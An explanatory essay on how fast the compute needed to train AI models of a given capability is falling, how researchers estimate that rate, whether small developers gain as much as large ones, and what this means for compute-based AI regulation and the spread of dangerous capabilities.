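# Faster algorithmic progress in AI and its consequences for security

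## The argument from cheaper training to wider danger

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the amount of computation needed to train an AI system of a given ability. It comes partly from better training methods and partly from better training data. As a result, an ability that only a few large companies could produce in one year later comes within reach of smaller companies, universities and eventually individuals. Most abilities that spread this way are harmless or useful, but some may be dangerous, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or designing pathogens. AI policy researchers worry that more actors could build or obtain dangerous systems, and that laws and treaties that work by controlling computing power could lose their effect.

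### Training a model and running it

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which use layers of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. How a network responds to an input depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in one layer affects the units in the next. To find good weights, the developer trains the network by giving it an example, measuring the error in its output, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeating this over billions or trillions of examples.

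The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge by exposing it to a huge and varied body of text, images or audio. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Post-training refines the model for use, either with further examples of particular tasks or with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. It usually takes less computation but more human labour than pre-training. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

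Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, in a training run. Each operation is a single elementary calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The total is easy to confuse with hardware speed, which engineers quote in FLOP per second. A cluster of chips that performs 10²⁰ operations a second needs a million seconds, or just under twelve days at full use, to perform 10²⁶. OpenAI used roughly 10²³ FLOP to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-4, in 2023, was the first training run to pass 10²⁵, according to figures in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

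Running a trained model is called inference, and running one copy takes far less hardware than training does. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) is a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It estimates that training a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable in existence, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it afterwards. Inference still takes a lot of computing in total, because so many people use the models at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload. A small group that wants one working copy needs only the weights and a modest amount of hardware.

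Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Developers cannot recall weights they have released, and outsiders can remove the safeguards more easily than from a model that stays on the company's own servers.

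Bengio and colleagues report that since early 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Training compute is still a useful guide to what a model can do, but it is less useful than it was when developers improved their models mainly by making them bigger.

### Two reasons why the price falls

The standard example comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers test programs that classify pictures. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues attribute such falls in cost to two separate trends.

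Training has become cheaper for two reasons. The first is better hardware price performance, the number of operations that a dollar buys. For the chips used in AI, it doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The second is algorithmic progress. Between 2012 and 2022, the number of operations needed to reach 93% accuracy on ImageNet halved every nine months. The paper combines the two in a formula. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*), and that budget yields a performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), so *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better methods improve *f*ₐ, so the two savings multiply. Over four years, the hardware trend gives a factor of 4 and the algorithmic trend a factor of about 40, or 160 together. The observed cost of training fell by a factor of a little over 200.

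The match is looser than it looks. The prices come from Stanford University's yearly *AI Index*. InfoQ (2022), a news site for software developers, quotes the index as showing a 223-fold fall since 2017, whereas Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* (2022) gives a fall of only 63.6% since 2018. If both figures follow the same series, the classifier already cost about $14 in 2018, and nearly all of the fall came in a single year. The example is therefore good evidence that the price of a fixed ability can collapse, but a poor basis for estimating a yearly rate. An image classifier is also much narrower than a modern language model. The early evidence for language models was thinner. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

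The two trends affect policy in different ways. Suppose a law applies to every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Cheaper chips let more developers afford a training run of that size, but they don't change which models the law covers, because the threshold doesn't depend on price. Algorithmic progress lets developers stay below the threshold while building models that would earlier have required a run above it.

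"Algorithmic progress" is also a slightly misleading name. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, prefers "software progress" and suspects that most of the improvement comes from better data, such as filtered text, examples generated by other models, and exercises written for particular skills. Epoch's definition is the one in general use. On a graph of capability against training compute, better methods or data shift the curve to the left, which means the same capability takes less compute. The size of the shift is called the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means the new method needs a fifth of the compute for the same result.

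### Why governments took an interest in compute

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, computing power and people who know how to combine them. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the easiest of these to govern, and give four reasons.

Computing power is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 high-end chips, of the kind Amazon had announced at the time, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Such clusters sit in industrial buildings that need permits and large power connections, though an owner could hide one underground or inside another facility. Computing power is also excludable, because two people cannot use the same chip for different jobs at the same moment, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect a user. Nobody can cut off access to a published algorithm in this way. The United States government tried to restrict RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s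 and failed. Finally, computing power is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory, whereas no comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team.

The fourth reason is that the supply chain is concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia designs more than 90% of data-centre GPUs. These shares date from the early 2020s, but Barnett still describes the chain as extremely concentrated in 2026.

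Training compute is also an appealing basis for regulation because it is known before a run starts. Governments would rather regulate dangerous abilities directly, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after release, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. Lawmakers have therefore tied duties to training compute, with thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53, the two examples in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

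Control through compute depends on conditions that can change, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. It works better when a given capability takes a lot of compute, when each unit of compute is expensive, and when a large run needs a large data centre. Algorithmic progress weakens the first condition, cheaper hardware weakens the second, and distributed training, which splits one run across several sites, could weaken the third. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn that methods needing little communication between sites could make training runs harder to detect. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), start-ups have already used such methods across continents to pre-train models with up to 10 billion parameters (the weights and similar numbers inside a network). It is unclear whether distributed training can keep pace with the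 frontier.

### The argument, step by step

Put together, these pieces give an argument with four premises and a conclusion, which is itself open to challenge:

1. The training compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls fast.
2. Smaller actors share in the gain, so capabilities that only the largest developers could produce come within their reach.
3. Some of the capabilities that spread in this way are dangerous.
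4. Defenders do not get enough time, or enough advantage from stronger models of their own, to offset the danger.
5. Controls on compute therefore lose their hold.

Pilz and colleagues made most of the first four steps of this argument in 2023, with more hedging than the list suggests. They expect dangerous abilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and to reach others later, which leaves time to prepare. They also argue that the same efficiency gains that help a small developer catch up let a large one pull further ahead.

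Barnett makes the fullest recent case for the fifth step. He considers an international agreement that bans training above a set amount of compute and gathers all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model may come to need less compute than the limit allows in those centres, so governments have to lower the limit. Clusters too small for anyone to monitor also become large enough to train such a model. He cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, so a tenfold fall would take between about seven months and about two years. He thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint, and rates continued algorithmic progress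 among those that are almost impossible to reverse.

He adds that the first such model would be a worry whoever trains it, because governments would then have to control inference as well as training, on every cluster big enough to run a copy. Far more machines could run the model than could have trained it.

Some of the steps can hold without the others. If steps 1 and 2 hold, a limit set in FLOP becomes less effective at restricting a fixed capability, even if defenders are doing well. But a weaker limit matters much less if defence works. The argument can therefore be wrong about future harm and still be a valid criticism of a particular law.

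Each step of this argument has critics. Parker Whitfill has argued that one prominent estimate of how fast training gets cheaper wrongly treats all laboratories as equally efficient, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. The estimate's co-author, writing for Epoch AI, calls this objection potentially devastating. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the largest savings grow with the size of the training run, which would favour developers who can already afford large runs. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to assess how much material obstacles still hold back people who seek biological or chemical weapons. Pilz and colleagues suggest that owners of stronger models could defend software by finding flaws before others use weaker models to exploit them, though they doubt that the same approach would work in biotechnology.

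The conclusion about controls is the most disputed step. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance gradually becomes less effective at controlling any fixed level of capability, but they expect the most capable models to keep needing enormous, and therefore governable, amounts of compute for as long as larger training runs continue to yield gains. Mueller, a sceptic whose view *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses, doubts that governments ever had much control over AI compute. He regards it as "just distributed computing", which nobody could govern without total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure.

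## How fast the compute requirement is falling

Barnett gives a range for how fast the required compute is falling, from a factor of 3 to 60 per year. The low figure comes from language models of 2012 to 2023, and the high figure comes from models of 2023 to 2025. The estimates differ so much partly because the field changed and partly because researchers measured different things.

Some researchers give the rate as a factor per year and others as a halving time, the number of months the compute requirement takes to halve. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the halving time is 12 / log₂ *r* months, and a thousandfold fall takes 3 / log₁₀ *r* years.

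| Fall per year | Halving time | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 3.0 years |
| 60× | 2.0 months | 1.7 years |

If the compute requirement fell a thousandfold, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would take 10²³, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Governments would have more than six years before that happened if the requirement fell at a steady 3× a year, and about twenty months at 60×.

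### Following the cheapest model to a fixed score

The simpler way to estimate the rate is to choose a test and a score, find the first model that reached that score, and look for later models that matched it with less compute. The researcher then fits a line through the models that each set a new record for the least compute used. The slope of the line is the rate of progress.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made an early estimate of this kind for image classifiers in 2020. They re-implemented popular open-source models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports their result as a 44-fold fall in the compute required. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* reports that the requirement halved every 16 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 1.7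 a year.

Estimates of how much compute later methods save depend heavily on the target score. An early model can reach an easy score with a little extra compute, so the saving appears small. It might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard score, which makes the saving appear enormous. Epoch AI found that the choice of score can change the estimate by around a factor of ten.

The line may also depend on very few models. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 reached similar performance with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold saving were repeated every month, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. In its 2026 review of the evidence, Epoch AI treats such cases as obvious outliers and prefers the median over many scores, but it has less confidence in the method because of them.

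### Fitting a curve to many models

The other approach is to assume an equation that links capability, compute and date, then fit it to data from all the models at once. Nobody has to choose a particular score. According to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), the drawbacks are that the fit needs a lot of good data, which is scarce, and that the assumed equation is unlikely to be exactly true.

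Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used this approach for language models. They started from a known pattern in how a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of a text, falls as the model and its training data grow:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and the remaining letters are constants. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*. The paper treats better methods as equivalent to a larger model and more data, so the "effective" *N* and *D* grow exponentially over time even when the real quantities stay the same. One can use the fitted growth rates to calculate how much less compute a newer model needs to reach the same loss.

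The data cover 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with results on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The team compared about 90 versions of the equation. In its preferred version, the compute requirement halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7× reduction each year (1.8× to 6.3×), which most later writers round to 3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study for its figure of 2× to 6× a year.

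Developers scaled up their models and improved their methods over the same years, so the two effects are hard to separate. The fitted rate implies a compute saving of about 22,000× from 2014 to 2023, but the team found no saving as large as 10,000× anywhere in its data. It also reports no compelling evidence that modern methods let extremely small models match much larger ones.

Models soon score close to full marks on any one test, which makes long trends hard to follow. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale. They assigned each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve with the gap between them. They then related capability to training compute *F*:

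*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

The slope *k* is how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. The team estimated *k* at 0.168 using three generations of Meta's Llama models, chosen because the models within a generation share a training recipe but differ in compute. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

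The weak point is *k*, which comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 models alone give 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 models give 20×. Taking the uncertainty within each generation into account, the range runs from 1× to 50×. Other reasonable choices move the central figure too:

- Estimating *k* from all models with known compute gives 2.7× or 3.5×.
- Following the models with the best methods, whether or not they were the most capable, gives 9×.
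- A plain regression of capability on compute and date gives 20×.

As a check, the team also used the fixed-score method, which gave results from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. The equation also assumes the same saving at every size of training run, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that savings vary greatly with size.

### Estimates for recent models

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the fixed-score method to models from 2023 to 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages scores on several benchmarks. For each level of the index, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. Across these lines, the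 required compute fell by a median of 16× a year. A weighted mean, with weights Scher chose himself, is close to 60×.

The two summaries differ mainly because of one level of the index, at which the requirement appears to fall 30,000-fold a year. Without that level, the weighted mean would be about 25×. Scher expects an overall rate of 20× for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

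In the discussion under the post, one commenter argued that the result came mostly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Starting a trend line from an inefficient model makes almost any competent successor look like a large advance. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16×, while the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×. The commenter withdrew the claim that these models drove the result, but still thought the drop in the mean was large for two data points and preferred the median.

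Scher and the critic then compared forecasts for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025 that took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher expected that a year after its release, a developer would need about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP to match its score, a 20-fold fall. The critic expected 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a fall of about 13-fold, though he thought that scores of this kind exaggerate catch-up progress. Both agreed that catch-up progress is faster than 3× a year.

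Epoch AI's review gives a slightly lower best guess of 10× a year, counting all training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Its author, who co-wrote the 2024 study, says the guess might change from one day to the next. He surveyed published estimates and found error bars ranging from 1.1× to 300× a year.

The review compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute: GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from 2025. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects. One can use the scores of other GPT models to estimate how much extra compute older methods would have needed for the same improvement. The result is progress of 2× to 5× a year, or a factor of about 30 to 3,000 over five years. One pair of models and one exam are not enough to establish the general rate, but the comparison makes it hard to believe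 that there was little progress.

Other estimates fall at the lower end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about 4× a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price users pay to run a model with a given benchmark score falls by 5× to 10× a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about 3× a year to better algorithms. This is only an indirect check on training compute, because algorithms that reduce the compute needed for inference don't necessarily reduce the compute needed for training.

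### Why the estimates disagree

The 2024 study covers only pre-training, so it misses recent gains from post-training. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, brought roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. The newer studies include part of these gains, but developers rarely publish how much compute they use for post-training. A study that counts the gains but omits that compute overstates the rate of progress.

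Reasoning also moves some of the compute from training to inference. To check his result, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released seven and a half months apart. The later one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about an eleventh of the training compute. But it wrote about seven times as much text on the tests, and Scher estimates that it cost more to run on them. He thinks the higher running cost matters little for catastrophic risk, because a single harmful task would cost far less than many bad actors can spend. His critic replied that running costs do matter for the kinds of work models are economically useful for today.

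Researchers also disagree about what the improvement consists of. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10× a year, the later model's methods should be about a million times more efficient, yet the two networks are not very different in design. The largest design change that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured was the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They estimated its compute-equivalent gain at about 7, or roughly a fifth of all algorithmic progress over nine years on a logarithmic scale.

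Better data could account for much of the rest, and Epoch AI suspects that it drives most of the improvement. Early developers trained models on largely uncurated web pages, while later developers spend heavily on better data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had over $1 billion in revenue. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because some studies that try to exclude models trained on other models' output still find very fast progress. The 2024 study can't show how much better data contributed, because its equation doesn't distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

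If data are the main cause, the compute requirement will fall at different rates for different skills, because models improve most at the skills developers collect data for. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found a sign of this: over the same period, the efficiency gains shared across developers were 7.5× on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 11× on a mathematics test. A government could not infer from either figure how quickly the compute needed to design a pathogen, for example, is falling.

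Benchmark scores can also rise without a matching gain in capability, because test questions leak into training data and developers may tune their models to well-known tests. Both problems probably affect newer models more, which would inflate the estimated rate of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked for this by estimating capabilities twice, once from benchmarks on which leading laboratories publish results and once from benchmarks on which they do not. The first set gave estimates 0.12 units higher, about a fifth of a year's progress at the paper's estimated rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. These problems therefore probably explain only a small part of the trend.

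### The objection that laboratories differ

In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) objects to the 2024 study's statistical method, which assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. The argument is as follows, with the equation reduced to its data term.

The estimated rate is the speed at which loss falls from year to year with the amount of data held fixed, divided by the exponent β, which sets how quickly loss falls as developers add data. If laboratories with better methods train on less data, because they can already beat their rivals without more, the models with the most data tend to have the worst methods. Extra data then looks less useful than it is, so β comes out too small and the estimated rate too high. If the best laboratories have the most data instead, the estimated rate comes out too low.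 In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated as 93% when better methods went with less data, and as 16.5% when they went with more.

Whitfill argues that the published rate is too high, citing experiments that vary the data while keeping the methods fixed. These give a β of around 0.37, whereas the 2024 study's fit gives about 0.04. The rate is calculated by dividing by β, so a value nine times too small would make the rate nine times too fast. If this correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, and progress would be only about 1.1× a year. A thousandfold fall in the compute requirement would then take about sixty years, which would remove most of the reason to worry about training with little compute.

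Whitfill presents this as a first-pass argument. The two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 study attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

Two later results make such a slow rate unlikely. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b come from the same company, so differences between laboratories cannot explain the gap in their scores. Mertens and colleagues analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and allowed for a different level of efficiency at each major developer, so a lasting advantage of one company over another does not distort the trend. The 7.5-fold gain they found comes to about 3.5× a year, measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last.

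Their data also confirm Whitfill's premise. Among smaller models, some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. Even within one company, a model near the top of the range is about 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom, after allowing for release date. A fixed allowance for each company cannot remove differences within a company, so some bias may remain. Whitfill suggests that researchers could avoid this problem by running experiments that assign methods or compute at random, or by finding cases in which something unrelated to the quality of a laboratory's methods changed how much compute it used.

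### Which rate matters for the spread of capabilities

Catch-up progress, meaning the fall in the compute needed to reproduce what a leading model can already do, matters most for who can build a dangerous system. A small group only needs to reproduce such a capability a year or two later, not advance the frontier. Progress at the frontier, meaning how much the best performance attainable on a given budget rises with better methods, matters more for forecasting what the leading companies will build next.

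Catch-up is likely to be faster because the first developer to reach a capability has often used more compute than necessary. Later developers also know that the capability is attainable, may learn how it was achieved, and can train on the first model's output.

In Mertens and colleagues' data, shared methods improved by about 3.5× a year, but the smallest training run that reached a modest MMLU-Pro score shrank faster. Over a little more than two years, it shrank 50-fold among the major developers, or at least 5× a year. With small developers included, it shrank by a factor of close to 8,000, or at least 50× a year. The 50× rate depends on whichever small model happened to be the most efficient, so it has the same weakness as every fixed-score estimate.

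On this evidence, 3× a year is too low as a planning figure for proliferation. It describes older models, leaves out post-training and does not measure catch-up. The 60× figure depends too heavily on one level of one index. Epoch AI's 10× is the most defensible central value, as long as it is reported with its interval of 2× to 50×. A thousandfold fall in the compute requirement would take ten years at 2× a year and less than two years at 50×.

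More recent work has not narrowed the range. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses existing estimates of the rate as an input to a model of AI research. Tadepalli found that these estimates differ by an order of magnitude, more than those for any other input he used.

Estimates from the fixed-score method describe the most efficient developers at each capability level. They count only the compute used to train the finished model, not failed runs or experiments, and they don't account for the expertise needed to use the methods. A newcomer with the same chips could therefore need far more compute to get the same result.

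## Whether small developers gain as much as large ones

A single yearly rate, whether 3× or 10×, implies that better methods save the same proportion of compute in every training run. If most of the saving appears only in large runs, small developers get little of it, and the second premise of the argument is weaker than it looks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, is the main study to raise this possibility. The team ran experiments to find out why 2023 methods needed so much less compute than 2012 methods.

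### A saving that changes with the size of the run

Suppose a developer trains a model by an old method with *C* FLOP, and a new method reaches the same performance with *C* / *f*(*C*) FLOP. The function *f* is the compute-equivalent gain, which can vary with *C*. If *f* is always 3, a student and a large company both save two-thirds of their compute. If the improvement is scale-dependent, *f* grows with *C*. It might be 2 for a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

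Gundlach's team began with ablations, experiments in which researchers replace one part of a working system with an older part and measure how much worse the system gets. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and measured how much compute it needed to reach a fixed loss with each change. The gains were modest. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a workable range reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, a newer procedure for adjusting the weights reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a better way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44.

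The combined gains were also smaller than the product of the separate ones. The separate effects of four improvements made since the first Transformers multiply to 3.55×, but the measured gain from all four together was 1.33×. The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the kind of network researchers commonly used for language before 2017. The separate effects multiplied to 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. The likely reason is that the parts of a modern system suit one another, so putting one old part into it does more damage than that part did in its original system. The team compares this to fitting a Model T engine in a modern car.

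The ablations left out some improvements that are hard to test in small models, so the team included estimates from other studies: 2× for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, 3× for better datasets, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into pieces. This brought the total to about 76×. Even that may be too high, because these gains could also overlap. The 2024 study that gave the 3× yearly rate had estimated 22,000× for roughly the same period.

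### Where the rest of the gain could come from

To explain the gap, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, on the same text, and fitted a curve to the results. The part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute:

*L* − *E* = *A* · *C*^(−α)

Here *E* is the loss that no amount of training removes, and a larger α means that extra compute helps more. The fitted α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. Setting the two losses equal gives a gain that is itself a power of compute:

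*f*(*C*) ∝ *C*^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ *C*^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. A Transformer built with 2017-style parts had an α of 0.089, almost the same as the modern Transformer's. The later refinements meant Transformers needed somewhat less compute to train at every size, but they hardly changed how well Transformers scale.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule under which a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use about 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow at roughly the same rate (the Chinchilla rule, named after their model). Gundlach's team compared the two rules by assuming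 DeepMind's equation was correct, without training any models. They calculated that switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 7 at 10²³ FLOP.

The team then extrapolated both effects to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its estimate of the trend in large training runs for 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
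|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Improvements with the same effect at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total gain corresponds to about 2.1× a year and leaves a factor of 6.5 between this reconstruction and the 2024 estimate. These figures come from the revised paper. The original 2025 version gave a total of more than 20,000× at 10²³ FLOP, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and other commentaries quote that older figure.

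The extrapolation is the weakest part of the work. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight older GPUs. Epoch AI objected that the original version extended its results over five orders of magnitude of compute, and the revised version extends them almost as far. If the difference between the two values of α is 25% smaller or larger than estimated, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curve fixed to the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The exact total is therefore unreliable, but the conclusion that a few scale-dependent changes produced most of the measured gain is more robust, because it held in every variation the team tried.

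### Advances that need large runs to show their value

A few months earlier, researchers at XLab, a group at the University of Chicago, had drawn a similar distinction, sorting past advances by whether they work in small models (Josephson 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). Compute-independent advances help at small scale and keep helping as runs grow. Compute-dependent advances do little for a small model, or even make it worse, and help only with a lot of compute. Layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal numbers in range, helped even the small networks of 2016. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, showed little benefit when its inventor tested it on small models in 2019 but became important as models grew.

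The group tested several advances on a scaled-down version of GPT-2, and three compute-independent ones gave a combined gain of about 3.5×. Josephson estimates that major compute-dependent advances gave a gain of 10× to 50× or more, and attributes perhaps 99% of the historical improvement to them. That share is a judgement based mainly on published results, since the group could not afford large experiments. Gains from the compute-independent advances also varied with model size. When the group repeated the tests on a model about twice as large, their combined gain fell to 1.8×, so some improvements may help small developers more than large ones.

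If the most valuable advances look unpromising in small experiments, the companies with the most compute are the most likely to find them. The researcher Tom Davidson disputes this, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress has not slowed even though fewer organisations can afford runs close to the frontier. Josephson replies that what a leading laboratory now calls a small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of top-end GPUs, far more than independent researchers have.

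Josephson is probably right that large laboratories have an advantage in discovering new methods, but the advantage lasts only as long as they keep those methods secret. Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published its Chinchilla results. Anyone could then adopt both without repeating the experiments behind them.

### How small is small?

Gundlach's team concludes that large developers have gained much more from better algorithms than small ones. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the team estimates that algorithms improved efficiency by perhaps 20× in a decade, less than the 32× it attributes to ten years of better hardware. On this view, a person with very little compute benefits mainly from cheaper chips.

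Forethought's 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* expresses the finding as a rate. Using the original version of the paper, it puts the total gain at 21,400× if training runs grow as they did historically, so that the compute requirement halves about every 7 months. If every run is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is only 155× and the halving time is about 13 months. Nearly all of that slower progress still comes from the switch to the Transformer. The revised paper implies a halving time of about 11 months at the frontier, so both of Forethought's halving times need recalculating, but they illustrate how much the rate depends on the size of the run.

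Forethought infers that a fixed cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than the usual estimate of 3× algorithmic progress a year suggests. This is right for a cap near 10¹⁸ FLOP, but that is so little compute that a current data-centre GPU, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, could finish the run in under an hour. In a month, one GPU could supply around 10²¹ FLOP and a hundred around 10²³, about as much as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

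A start-up or university laboratory with a hundred GPUs can therefore train with well over the amount of compute at which the study finds a gain in the thousands. OpenAI used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which is also far above the study's reference point for 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The experiments are good evidence that better algorithms have done little for someone whose whole budget is 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁸ FLOP. They are much weaker evidence about the difference between a start-up and a leading company, because both can do training runs large enough to benefit from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling.

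### Copying a large run

For a developer who wants to match an existing model, rather than build the best model that a small budget can buy, the *C* in *f*(*C*) is the compute that the *first* developer used with the older method. If that developer followed the Kaplan rule with 10²⁰ FLOP, a follower who adopts the Chinchilla rule needs slightly less compute to match the result. If the first run took 10²³ FLOP, the follower needs only about a seventh as much. A scale-dependent improvement therefore reduces the compute needed to copy a large run by a larger proportion than for a small run, though the follower must still be able to afford the remaining compute.

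The paper offers a better reason to expect slower proliferation. Much of the historical gain came from replacing the LSTM, which was a one-time change. The paper illustrates this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays constant at 2×. If a company first reaches a capability with today's methods, the compute needed to reproduce it falls only when someone finds better methods. A historical rate measured against LSTMs cannot show how often that will happen.

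The constant 2× is disputed. Forethought cites two studies of mixture-of-experts networks that found larger gains, 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, both growing with compute. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but if either is right, the benefit of this recent improvement to the Transformer also depends on scale.

Even so, the compute requirement has kept falling since the Transformer became standard. Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold fall among major developers that came years after the Transformer replaced the LSTM, so that switch can't explain it. Company-specific techniques contributed about as much to this fall as methods shared across the field, so an outsider would not automatically get the full reduction.

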